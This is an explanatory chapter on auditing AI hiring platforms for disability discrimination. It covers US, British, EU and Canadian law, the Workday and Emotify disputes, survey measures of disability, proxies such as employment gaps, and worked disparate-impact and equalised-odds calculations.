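A ratio of 0.8 has never been the legal line between lawful and unlawful hiring, although auditors sometimes treat it as one. The federal agencies that adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 explained a year later that it was a "rule of thumb" for noticing serious discrepancies, not a legal definition. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices observed that it had been no more than a rule of thumb for the courts either.

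The four-fifths rule has even less authority over disability. The 1978 guidelines expressly exclude the duties not to discriminate against disabled people that federal law already contained. The ADA, passed in 1990, sets no numerical threshold. An auditor who says that disabled applicants "pass" at 0.8 is therefore using a threshold from a different body of law. A low ratio is still a good reason to investigate further.

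### Federal retreat and state resistance

In April 2024, several federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, declared that existing civil rights law applied to automated systems (Justice Department, *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights*, 2024). A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law (Executive Order 14281). The government no longer uses disparate impact to prove workplace discrimination, according to CXM (2026), though private plaintiffs still can.

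The order may have less practical effect on AI hiring than it appears to. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI. It had only filed a brief supporting a private plaintiff.

In September 2026 the attorneys general of fourteen states, including California and New York, took the opposite position in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable and that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. Their guidance is not a court ruling, but they are right that an executive order can't amend the ADA. Connecticut did not join the guidance, but since 1 October 2026 its law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, as Mills (2026) reports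 in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

The dispute matters less for the ADA's duties to individuals, because a blind applicant who asks for a usable test doesn't need a theory of disparate impact.

### The disability claims against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Some of these jobs required assessments or personality tests. He alleges that these are likely to reveal mental health disorders and that people with his conditions tend to do worse on them. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court, N.D. California, 2024) also records his claim that he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

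In that order, Judge Rita Lin let him proceed with claims of disparate impact based on race, age and disability. She dismissed his claim that Workday intended its customers to discriminate. She also accepted that Workday, a software vendor, might be liable as an agent of the employers. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order doesn't establish that any test harmed him.

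Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, joined the case later. In March 2026 Lin dismissed her disability claim. As Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the complaint hadn't alleged that the screening tools could detect Hughes's conditions. Her lawyers then amended it to describe a *proxy*, a recorded variable that stands in for another. They alleged that hiring tools can infer illness from medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and screen people out on that basis.

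On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss the amended claim, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) accurately reports. Workday had argued that the new allegations went beyond the changes the court had permitted, and Lin held that they didn't, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The ruling did not endorse the proxy theory, though a reader of the news report could easily think it did. Lin did not decide whether Workday's software penalises gaps in employment.

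The plaintiffs asked on 14 September 2026 for permission to sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The proposed classes include one for disability. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November, and Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. She has already given preliminary approval to a collective action with more than 15,000 members, but it covers only age discrimination. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against disabled applicants.

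Workday denies the claims and says its technology looks only at job qualifications, not at traits such as disability. This doesn't answer the proxy theory, since a model that never receives a diagnosis can still mark someone down for a year away from work. Workday's other arguments, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), are harder to dismiss. Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If so, a long list of rejections is poor evidence against the software. An auditor would need to know which applications each feature scored and what happened to them next.

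### The complaint about Emotify

A test can be unlawful even if disabled people pass it as often as everyone else. On 6 October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its Northern California affiliate filed a complaint with California's Civil Rights Department about Emotify, a test sold by Criteria Corporation. Job applicants taking Emotify must interpret facial expressions and match them to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU (2026) alleges that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism and related conditions.

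The ACLU bases two legal arguments on this resemblance. The first is that Emotify may screen out autistic people who could do the job. The ACLU's announcement cites the similarity to diagnostic tests as evidence but gives no pass rates for autistic applicants. Criteria's customers might reply that some jobs, such as counselling, require people to recognise emotions. That reply would be much weaker from an employer hiring programmers.

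The second argument is that the test probably counts as a medical examination or an inquiry about disability. The ADA and California law both forbid these before a conditional job offer. Neither relevance to the job nor equal pass rates is a defence to a medical examination at that stage. An auditor would have to compare Emotify's questions with those of the clinical tests and find out what an applicant's answers reveal about her health.

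An earlier case gives the ACLU some support. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a psychological test was a medical examination even though the employer said it used the test only to measure personality traits. But that test was a clinical instrument designed partly to reveal mental illness, and the ACLU alleges only that Emotify resembles such an instrument. The ACLU has asked the department to investigate, and its claims remain allegations.

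### Britain and the duty to adjust in advance

American employers can often wait for an applicant to ask for help, but British law requires more of some organisations. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, argue that disability needs its own approach to AI fairness because the Equality Act 2010 treats it differently from race or sex.

The British counterpart of disparate impact is *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when a rule or practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Claimants may use statistics but don't have to. Nor must they explain why the rule or practice disadvantages the group, which helps them when nobody can say how a model reached its scores.

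Disabled people have two further protections. One is against *discrimination arising from disability*, unfavourable treatment because of something that results from their disability. Binns and Kirkham explain that the claimant needn't compare herself with anyone else, and that the "something" need only have had more than a trivial influence on the treatment. A gap in employment after cancer treatment would seem to qualify. But the employer must have known about the disability or had reason to know, which may be hard to show if all it had was a CV. The employer can also try to justify the treatment.

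The other protection is the duty to make *reasonable adjustments*, the British term for accommodations. Employers have this duty towards individuals whose disability they know about or ought to know about. Organisations that provide services or carry out public functions must also prepare for disabled people they haven't yet met. A public careers service that offered the platform's test to anyone for practice might have to make the page work with screen readers before any blind person visited, while an employer using the same test could wait until a blind person applied.

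The duty to prepare in advance addresses the fault of leaving people out of the standard, because designers have to consider disabled people from the start. Under the employer's duty, the original design can stay as it is until someone has trouble with it.

Binns and Kirkham stress that "reasonable" is more demanding than it sounds. Courts have required expensive adjustments, and an adjustment can be reasonable even if it has only some prospect of working. However, the organisation may choose which adjustment to make. It also doesn't have to change the basic character of a service, so Binns and Kirkham think the provider of an intrinsically AI-based service probably needn't offer an alternative without AI.

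British law also lets organisations treat disabled people more favourably than others, and adjustments often require it. An auditor who reports every difference between groups as bias may therefore object to help that the law requires.

Under the Equality Act, a person who causes or induces someone else to discriminate can also be liable, and Binns and Kirkham warn that inaccurate expert advice could count as doing so. An auditor would therefore be rash to tell an employer that its test is lawful just because the disparate-impact ratio is 0.95.

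Binns and Kirkham expect similar conclusions to hold in European Union countries because much British equality law derives from EU law. The EU's employment equality directive of 2000 requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation unless the burden would be disproportionate. The main obstacle in Britain is enforcement, since disabled people usually have to bring their own cases and often have to pay for them.

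### What audit laws and standards require

New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't require audits to cover disability, and it sets no ratio that a tool must reach. Employers must tell candidates how to request an accommodation or another selection process if other laws entitle them to one, but the city's law doesn't require employers to offer another process. An employer could therefore publish perfect ratios for a test that no blind person can finish. Mills puts the penalty for breaking the law at up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but an employer who has posted the required figures hasn't broken it.

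Canada has a voluntary standard that deals directly with disability. CAN-ASC-6.2:2025, published in December 2025, covers how organisations buy, deploy and monitor AI systems, and it calls for disabled people to take part in purchasing decisions. Canadian HR Reporter's *Does your hiring AI comply with accessibility law, not just privacy law?* (2026) recommends it as a benchmark for employers in Ontario, who already have binding duties to accommodate disabled applicants. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 staff have also generally had to disclose in public job advertisements that they use AI to screen applicants. The article warns that disclosure doesn't make a test accessible, and that an applicant may get through every screen and still lose marks because the system scores a stutter as uncertainty.

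The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems that screen job applicants as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also meet the accessibility requirements in two existing EU directives, without waiting for a disabled person to complain. The Act doesn't set a minimum ratio. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so an auditor needs to check which date now applies.

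### Equal rates, individual access, or both

The evidence an auditor should collect depends on the legal question:

| Legal question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Does a neutral practice disproportionately exclude disabled people? | Selection rates at each stage of hiring |
| Did a criterion screen out this applicant without good reason? | What the criterion measures, compared with the tasks of the job |
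| Does the score reflect her skill or her impairment? | Trials of the test by people who use screen readers and other aids |
| Can she get an adjustment in time? | Records of past requests, and a trial request |
| Does the test amount to a medical examination? | A comparison of its questions with clinical tests |

Only the first row mainly concerns group statistics. An auditor who checks only for equal rates gets a figure that outsiders can understand and compare, but it may hide the fact that some people can't use the test, which repeats the fault of ignoring conversion.

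Checking individual access alone has a different weakness. If a model marks down gaps in employment, the people it rejects for them may never find out, so they can't ask for an adjustment. Every page might work with a screen reader while the model turned away cancer survivors over such gaps. Selection rates could reveal a pattern that no individual applicant could notice.

An auditor of the hiring platform should therefore do both, starting with access. Until blind applicants can use the test, their scores are weak evidence of their ability, and the auditor can't tell whether a gap in selection rates comes from the web page or from the model. Once the page is accessible, the auditor can compare rates, but only with some record of which applicants are disabled.

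## Recording disability: categories, functioning questions and proxies

An auditor could identify disabled applicants by asking whether they consider themselves disabled, applying a legal definition, looking for a diagnosis or checking who receives disability benefits. The auditor could also ask applicants what they find difficult, or infer disability from how they behave. Each method identifies a different group, and the differences can be large enough to reverse an audit's result.

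### Self-identification, law, diagnosis and benefits

Self-identification, usually by tick box, finds people who think of themselves as disabled and don't mind telling an employer. It misses many people with diabetes or a bad back, who may never have thought the word applied to them, and some Deaf people who see themselves as a linguistic minority. An auditor who relies on it assumes that people are the best judges of whether they are disabled.

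A legal definition suits an audit that has to show compliance. Under Britain's Equality Act, a person is disabled if she has an impairment with a substantial and long-term adverse effect on her ability to carry out normal day-to-day activities. "Long-term" usually means twelve months or more, and a condition that comes and goes can qualify. Binns and Kirkham list dyslexia, depression, severe eczema and a peanut allergy among the conditions that tribunals have accepted, and say that about 18% of working-age people meet the definition. The definition leaves out most people with temporary injuries. Applying it also requires someone to judge whether an effect is "substantial", which few applicants could do without advice.

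Recording disability by diagnosis applies the medical model. It counts only people whom a doctor has diagnosed, so it misses those who can't afford a doctor or are still on a waiting list. An auditor can also learn little from a diagnosis about how someone will fare on the hiring platform, because two people with the same eye disease may use different software, or none.

Benefit receipt is easy to verify, but it identifies only people who applied for a benefit and met its rules. Recipients are a poor sample for a hiring audit. In the United States, for example, Social Security Disability Insurance goes to people whose conditions keep them from substantial work, so most disabled jobseekers won't be receiving it. Benefit records also often disagree with surveys. *Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* (2026), an article in the US Social Security Administration's journal, cites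 an earlier finding that 34% of people on federal disability benefits answered "no" to all six disability questions in US census surveys.

### Questions about functioning

Survey researchers often avoid the word "disabled" and ask people what they have difficulty doing. The best-known set of such questions is the Washington Group Short Set, which comes from a group of national statistical agencies that the United Nations Statistical Commission set up in 2001. According to *Measuring disability and monitoring the UN Convention* (Madans, Loeb and Altman, 2011), the aim is to identify most of the people who are at greater risk than the general population of restricted participation in society.

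The US Census Bureau has its own six questions in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey of households.

| | Washington Group Short Set | US census questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Difficulty, even if wearing glasses | Blind, or serious difficulty even when wearing glasses |
| Hearing | Difficulty, even if using a hearing aid | Deaf, or serious difficulty |
| Walking | Difficulty walking or climbing steps | Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs |
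| Thinking | Difficulty remembering or concentrating | Serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions |
| Self-care | Difficulty washing all over or dressing | Difficulty dressing or bathing |
| Sixth question | Difficulty communicating in one's usual language | Difficulty doing errands alone |
| Possible answers | No difficulty, some difficulty, a lot of difficulty, cannot do at all | Yes, no |
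| Usual cut-off for disability | At least one answer of "a lot of difficulty" or "cannot do at all" | At least one "yes" |

Both question sets draw on the World Health Organization's ICF, which covers body functions, activities and participation, along with environmental factors such as equipment and other people's attitudes. For activities, the ICF distinguishes *capacity*, what a person can do in a standard environment, from *performance*, what she does in her own. Capacity is not the same as capability, since it leaves out the surroundings she lives in. The short question sets blur the distinction between capacity and performance, because the seeing question allows for glasses but the walking question doesn't mention a wheelchair.

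The WHO also has a longer questionnaire, the Disability Assessment Schedule (WHODAS 2.0). The full version has 36 questions about the past 30 days, covering understanding and communicating, getting around, self-care, getting along with people, household and work activities, and taking part in society. Answers range from no difficulty to extreme difficulty, and the total score usually runs from 0 to 100. One question is about barriers in the person's surroundings, which brings WHODAS closer than the short sets to the idea that disability arises from an interaction between the person and those surroundings. But in the total score, a good result in one area can offset a bad one in another. The full version also includes a question about sexual activities, which makes it unsuitable for a job application.

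### How the question sets compare

In 2022 the Census Bureau tested a version of the Short Set, with the errands question added, as a replacement for its own disability questions, giving the two sets to comparable national samples. Steinweg, Young and colleagues (2023), in *2022 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report*, found that 13.9% of people counted as disabled on the existing questions, but 8.1% on the new ones with the usual cut-off. Including people who reported "some difficulty" raised the second figure to 31.7%.

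Interviews before the test found that people who reported "some difficulty" ranged from those who needed new glasses to adults on disability benefits. Steinweg and colleagues also describe an earlier health survey in which the same people answered both the Short Set and the census questions under comparison. Among those whose worst answer on the Short Set was "some difficulty", 37% said "yes" to at least one of the census questions. Neither cut-off is obviously right for such a mixed group.

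In *Comparative performance of disability measures*, Landes, Hall and colleagues (2025) studied adults who had reported in the US National Health Interview Survey that a condition clearly covered by the ADA limited their activities. They calculated what share of these adults each set of questions would classify as disabled.

| Condition limiting the person's activities | Disabled on census questions | Disabled on Short Set, usual cut-off |
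|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 94.4% | 67.5% |
| Vision | 91.4% | 65.5% |
| Intellectual disability | 88.9% | 50.9% |
| Other developmental disability | 83.0% | 51.9% |
| Birth defect | 82.5% | 50.8% |
| Diabetes | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Depression, anxiety or emotional problem | 80.3% | 46.1% |
| Cancer | 74.3% | 46.7% |

Most of these figures come from partly overlapping groups of respondents, though the results were similar when the researchers used only people who had answered both sets. About a third of the people fell below the usual Short Set cut-off even for vision, which both sets ask about directly.

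Hall, Kurth and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Measures Of Functional Difficulty With Self-Identified Disability*, gave both the census questions and the Short Set to 2,164 adults who had already reported a condition or impairment that affected their daily activities or required special equipment. Of these, 19.5% answered "no" to every census question. On the Short Set, 43.1% fell below the usual cut-off, but only 4.4% reported no difficulty at all. People with mental illness were the most likely to fall below the Short Set cut-off (58.7%), and people with chronic illness were the most likely to answer "no" to every census question (31.6%). Many participants were recruited through disability organisations, so these percentages may not hold for disabled people in general. The comparison between the two sets is more reliable, since the same people answered both.

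Hall and colleagues suggest that the counts are low partly because people who never use stairs, or who have good help with dressing, may truthfully report no difficulty. Their answers reflect their surroundings as well as their impairments, and what helps them at home may not help them use a badly built web page.

The gap is wider under the current ADA definition. Congress amended the Act in 2008 to cover impairments that substantially limit major bodily functions, such as normal cell growth, and the census questions have not changed since. According to *Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities*, only 34% of working-age adults who had ever had cancer, diabetes or epilepsy answered "yes" to any of the six census questions. Adding these conditions and major depression would raise the disability rate for adults under 65 from 11% to about 27%. The larger figure includes people who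 have recovered, so it would be a poor guide to how many people need help now. But it makes sense to include them in a hiring audit, because a model can penalise an applicant for a year of cancer treatment long after she is well.

### The dispute over the census questions

In October 2023, the Census Bureau proposed adopting the Short Set. Steinweg and colleagues give three arguments for it. More than 90 countries had used the questions, so Americans could compare their figures with theirs. Four possible answers describe people better than two. People above the usual cut-off also have more similar levels of difficulty than people who say "yes" to a census question.

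Opponents of the Census Bureau's proposal objected that it would lower the official disability rate by about 40%. *Comment on the Census Bureaus Proposal* (2023) argued that the existing questions already missed millions of people with chronic illnesses and mental health conditions, and that the Bureau proposed no new questions about either. Many organisations also criticised the Bureau for failing to involve disabled people (National Disability Rights Network, *Make It Count*, 2026). The Bureau received more than 12,000 comments on its planned survey changes, most of which raised concerns about the disability questions. It dropped the proposal in February 2024 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024), and its director later promised to keep the questions unchanged in 2025 and 2026 (Disability Scoop, *Census Hits Pause On Revising Disability Questions*, 2024).

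The opponents had a strong case against the cut-off but a weaker one against the four-point scale. A statistician who has people's answers on the full scale can publish results for several cut-offs, whereas a "yes" doesn't show how much difficulty a person has. Neither set deals with the complaint about chronic and mental illness.

Officials plan to cut the National Health Interview Survey, another national source of disability data, from 490 health questions for adults to between 200 and 225 by 2028. ABC News' *Americans with disabilities worry about proposed changes to major national health survey* (2026) reports fears that the shorter survey could count up to a quarter of wheelchair users, and more than a third of blind or deaf people, as not disabled. Officials expect the final cuts to be milder than earlier proposals.

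### Moving the cut-off on the hiring platform

Suppose 1,000 applicants to the hiring platform answer the Short Set. Eighty report a lot of difficulty or worse in at least one area, another 240 report some difficulty but nothing worse, and 680 report none. These shares are close to those in the Census Bureau's test. The platform selects 8 of the 80, 48 of the 240 and 136 of the 680.

| Cut-off for disability | Selection rate, disabled | Selection rate, everyone else | Disparate-impact ratio |
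|---|---|---|---|
| "A lot of difficulty" or worse | 8 / 80 = 0.10 | 184 / 920 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "Some difficulty" or worse | 56 / 320 = 0.175 | 136 / 680 = 0.20 | 0.875 |

With the lower cut-off, the ratio is above the four-fifths threshold, although the platform has made the same decisions. The ratio is higher because it averages the 80 people who did badly with 240 who did as well as everybody else.

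A strict cut-off can hide exclusion too. Suppose the test page works well but the model marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and most of the people affected have depression and report only some difficulty. The platform selects 16 of the 80 applicants who report at least a lot of difficulty, 24 of the 240 who report some and 136 of the 680 who report none. With the usual cut-off, disabled applicants seem to be doing well, with a selection rate of 0.20 compared with 0.17 for everyone else. With the lower cut-off, their rate is 0.125, compared with 0.20 for everyone else. An auditor who keeps the original answers can avoid the problem by calculating a rate for each level of difficulty.

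### Silence, change and outliers

Disabled job applicants have good reason not to disclose their disability. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, 2018) cites a field experiment in which employers responded favourably 26% less often when a cover letter disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome, though neither was likely to affect productivity in the job.

Non-disclosure need not distort an audit much if the disabled people who disclose are typical. Suppose the platform selects 10 of 100 disabled applicants and 180 of 900 others, so the true ratio of their selection rates is 0.5. If only 40 disabled people disclose and the platform selects 4 of them, the auditor wrongly counts the other 60 as non-disabled, but the ratio is still about 0.52. If instead the platform selects 8 of the 40 and 2 of the 60, disabled applicants appear to be slightly ahead. This could easily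 happen, because people with the most stigmatised conditions have the most to lose by disclosing them.

Some applicants skip questions. In the Census Bureau's test, about 5% of people left each Short Set question blank when answering for themselves. *Impact of Missing Values in the Self-Administered Washington Group Short Set* (Saito and Imahashi, 2025) notes that interviewers are supposed to ask these questions and that researchers know little about how accurately people answer them alone, as they would on a hiring website.

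A truthful answer can also go out of date. Hall and colleagues cite research in which more than half of the people who answered "yes" to a census question did not do so consistently over time. Some had probably recovered from an injury. A person with multiple sclerosis, though, may apply for one job during a relapse and another when she is well, so a single record made at registration will be wrong for one of the applications.

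People with several impairments are hard to fit into categories. A form that allows only one answer will record a deafblind applicant as deaf or as blind, and the platform's designers may then offer her captions or an audio version, neither of which she can use. Even a person's main disability may not show up under the question where an auditor expects it. Of the 589 people in the survey by Hall and colleagues who described their main disability as physical and said "yes" to at least one census question, 130 did not say "yes" to the one about walking.

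Trewin argues that this variety creates a problem for machine learning itself, because models learn patterns that many examples share. Developers may discard an unusual person's data as noise, and even if they keep it, the model may have too few similar people to learn from. Developers can often correct a shortage of women in the training data by adding more women, but disability takes too many forms and degrees for that to work as well. A more complex model could fit the unusual cases, but it might also memorise chance patterns in the data and predict badly for new applicants. The argument convincingly explains how models can fail disabled people, but Trewin reports no experiment showing how often they do. Even with better records, some groups of applicants will still be too small to compare.

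### What the law allows an auditor to know

Federal contractors used to be the main exception to the American restriction on asking applicants about disability. Under rules meant to encourage the hiring of disabled people, they had to invite applicants to disclose a disability on a standard government form. According to a notice on the U.S. Department of Labor's *Voluntary Self-Identification of Disability Form* page, an August 2026 rule discontinued the form from 21 September.

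Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* quotes the department's argument that the old rules made contractors ask questions "that the ADA explicitly forbids". Goldstein (2026) says in *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability* that the department thinks the ADA bars such questions to applicants without exception. Guidance written before the change, such as the ADA National Network's *When can an employer ask an applicant to "self-identify"*, allows questions that another federal law requires, for example about disabled veterans. Davidson (2026), in *On Labor Day, AAPD Strongly Condemns Department of Labor Actions*, accuses officials of "removing tools to provide equal opportunity for disabled workers". Auditors have lost a ready-made source of data on applicants, though the forms recorded only people who chose to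 disclose. It isn't clear that an employer could get round the ADA by having a platform or an auditor ask instead.

An American auditor can still recruit disabled volunteers to try the test. This would be in line with Trewin's proposal to probe models with test cases representing a broad range of disabled people. The volunteers can show whether the page works, but the auditor can't use their results to calculate the selection rate of real applicants.

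British employers have more freedom to collect the data. The Equality Act restricts questions about health before a job offer but allows them for monitoring diversity. Data protection law treats health information as especially sensitive, so an organisation needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to hold it. Monitoring equality of opportunity can be such a ground, provided the organisation doesn't use the data to make decisions about particular people. The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary.

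These limits can conflict with the duty to make adjustments. Binns and Kirkham point out that data protection law may restrict the use of disability status in an automated decision even when equality law in practice requires it. For example, a platform can't give a blind applicant extra time without information that she needs it.

In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that information which indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic gets the same protection as a direct statement of it. An auditor who infers illness from gaps in CVs may therefore be handling health data, under the same rules as one who asks about illness directly.

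### Proxies that no one recorded as disability

A model can learn to penalise employment gaps, the kind of proxy at issue in the Workday case, without ever receiving information about disability. Suppose recruiters have usually rejected people with long gaps in employment, and the platform's model learns from their decisions. It selects 5% of applicants who have been out of work for over a year and 20% of the rest. Suppose also that 40% of applicants who have had a serious illness have such a gap, compared with 10% of other applicants. The selection rates are then

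after serious illness: 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.14

everyone else: 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.185

and the disparate-impact ratio is about 0.76. Deleting the employment gap from the model's inputs may not help if the model can work it out from the dates on the CV.

The platform's designers use completion time as a proxy for skill, but on a page that works badly with screen readers it is also a proxy for blindness. Trewin gives the same example and compares it with a child-abuse screening tool in Pennsylvania that was biased against poor families because it relied heavily on their use of public assistance. A model that included disability benefits among its inputs could be biased against disabled people in the same way.

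Speech and writing can also show signs of disability. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) suggests that software may misjudge the emotions or personality of autistic people from their writing, and that this could harm them if an employer used the software in hiring. The paper presents most of its examples as hypotheses for researchers to test.

An auditor who used behaviour as a proxy for disability would find only applicants whose impairments show in the server logs, such as those who navigate entirely by keyboard. This would miss many screen reader users, because browsers don't normally send websites any sign that a screen reader is running. The same pattern can also have causes other than disability. A parent who spent three years at home with small children has the same gap in her CV as someone who spent them in treatment. If an auditor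 defines the disabled group by such gaps, finding that the model rejects people with gaps doesn't show how it treats disabled people.

### Does classification produce the disabled group?

Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Cripping AI*, want researchers to stop treating "disabled" and "non-disabled" as fixed categories and to examine how AI practices construct some people as disabled. They draw on crip theory, a branch of disability studies that reclaims a slur and asks who gets to decide which bodies and minds are normal. They note that clinicians dispute many diagnostic categories, and that who counts as disabled depends partly on the standard used.

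In the Census Bureau's figures, moving one cut-off changed the disabled share of the population from 8.1% to 31.7%. The cut-off determines who is counted as disabled, but it doesn't change the barriers people meet. For example, a blind applicant who can't find the submit button has that problem whether or not anyone has classified her as disabled.

The usual reply to such objections is that nobody can show that people are being excluded if they aren't counted. Trewin observes that without disability data it is hard to tell whether a system discriminates systematically. Hall and colleagues add that people who report no difficulty because they have good support also need to be counted if that support is to continue. The disability advocates and researchers whom the National Disability Rights Network brought together discussed fears about discrimination and how officials might use the data,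 but they also called for more detailed statistics.

The reply holds for a hidden penalty on employment gaps but is weaker for access, because an auditor can find a broken button without classifying anyone. An auditor can also record what went wrong when a person used the page, such as "could not submit the form by keyboard", without recording what sort of person she is. This would meet part of the objection, but Tang and colleagues also want disabled people to have a say in how researchers collect and interpret data about them, which no choice of categories can provide. Classification matters more when it decides what a person gets, as when officials use functioning scores to set care budgets.

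### Judging the sources by the four faults

| Source | Ignoring conversion | Leaving people out | Collapsing plural goods | Taking typical bodies as the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Yes: a tick reveals no barriers | People who reject the word or fear disclosure | Yes, with a single box | Mostly avoids it |
| Legal status | Partly: counts effects on daily life, but not on this test | People with short-term conditions | Yes: the answer is yes or no | Partly: refers to "normal" activities |
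| Diagnosis | Yes | People without access to a doctor | No, if conditions stay separate | Yes: measures departure from a medical norm |
| Benefit receipt | Yes | Most disabled people seeking work | Yes | Often: officials judge fitness for ordinary jobs |
| Functioning questions | Partly: answers reflect some aids and surroundings | Many people with chronic or mental illness | Only after someone applies a cut-off or adds up a total | Partly: ask about typical ways of moving and communicating |
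| Inference from behaviour | Partly: may show trouble with the page itself | People who leave no trace | Yes, if it ends in one label | Yes: treats unusual behaviour as a sign of disability |

The tick box is the closest of these to Rawls's use of income. Anyone can understand it and count the results, but it puts a deaf programmer and a driver with epilepsy in the same group and doesn't show what either needs. Functioning questions can detect more of these differences if the auditor keeps the separate answers, but applicants give up more privacy by answering them.

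Where the law permits, an auditor of the hiring platform would do best to ask applicants in confidence what they have difficulty doing and what got in their way during the test. Only the second question directly addresses conversion. Applicants should be able to answer it in their own words, because a list of barriers written by sighted designers will probably leave out those the designers have never encountered.

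## Running disparate-impact and equalised-odds tests on disability data

If the hiring platform has lawfully asked its applicants about disability and an auditor can fill in a confusion matrix for each group, the usual tests take a few minutes, but a platform that rejects every blind applicant can pass them.

### One employer's results

An employer with many vacancies sets a low cut-off, so about half of applicants get an interview. The auditor judges the platform's decisions against labels from an earlier timed test that all the applicants took.

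| | Non-disabled | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 100 |
| Qualified, selected | 400 | 32 |
| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 8 |
| Unqualified, selected | 100 | 12 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 400 | 48 |

The rates follow directly:

| | Non-disabled | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 500 / 1,000 = 0.50 | 44 / 100 = 0.44 |
| True positive rate | 400 / 500 = 0.80 | 32 / 40 = 0.80 |
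| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 0.20 | 12 / 60 = 0.20 |

The disparate-impact ratio is 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88, which is above the usual threshold of 0.8 (a rule of thumb, not a legal limit). Equalised odds holds exactly. The selection rates differ only because 50% of non-disabled applicants have the label "qualified", compared with 40% of disabled applicants.

An auditor could reasonably approve these results. But ten of the disabled applicants are blind and use screen readers. The earlier test worked as badly with their software as the platform's own test does, so all ten ran out of time and received the label "not qualified". The platform then rejected all ten, although each could do the job with an accommodation.

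The auditor missed this because the labels came from a test with the same barrier as the one under audit, and because the disabled group combined blind applicants with people who had no trouble using the page.

### A label that carries the barrier

With correct labels, 50 disabled applicants are qualified, and the platform selected 32 of them. Their true positive rate is 32 / 50 = 0.64, so a qualified disabled applicant had a 36% chance of rejection, compared with 20% for a qualified non-disabled applicant.

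If the platform rejects everyone whom the earlier test wrongly failed, the correction is simple:

corrected true positive rate = measured rate × (1 − share of qualified people with the wrong label)

Here the share is 10 / 50, so the corrected rate is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. An auditor who suspects the labels but can't replace them can try several values for the share. For example, if the earlier test had wrongly failed 5% of qualified disabled applicants, the corrected rate would be 0.76.

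The false positive rate was misleading too. The two groups' rates matched only because the auditor had counted the rejections of ten capable disabled people as correct. Without those ten, the disabled group has 50 unqualified applicants, of whom the platform selected 12, a rate of 0.24.

Suppose the platform's developers repair the page, and eight of the ten blind applicants get through. An auditor who still uses the old labels will count all eight as false positives. The false positive rate for disabled applicants rises to 20 / 60 = 0.33, against 0.20 for everyone else, so equalised odds fails. Repairing the page has made the audit result worse, and developers who had promised to satisfy equalised odds would have a reason to reject some of the blind applicants again.

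Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) warn about this use of fairness metrics in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They argue that fairness metrics are especially vulnerable to this, and that enforcing one can harm the people it was meant to protect. They also distinguish a person's actual qualities from the measurements used in their place. In their example, an employer trains a model to predict staff appraisal scores, which capture only part of how good an employee is and may reflect managers' prejudices.

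Appraisals wouldn't solve the platform's problem, because only people the employer hired have them, and the employer never interviewed the ten blind applicants. If it had hired them into an office whose software didn't work with screen readers, their appraisals might have been poor for the same reason their test scores were.

Even correct labels would not help with people who are missing from the data. Some blind applicants may give up before they submit the test, and the platform may keep no record of them. Guo and colleagues point out that people can also go missing because many online systems use task completion times to tell real users from bots or spammers, and people who use screen readers, magnifiers or switches may have unusual times. If the platform discarded slow tests as invalid, the audit would omit the ten blind applicants, and the ratio for the remaining 90 disabled applicants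 would be 0.98.

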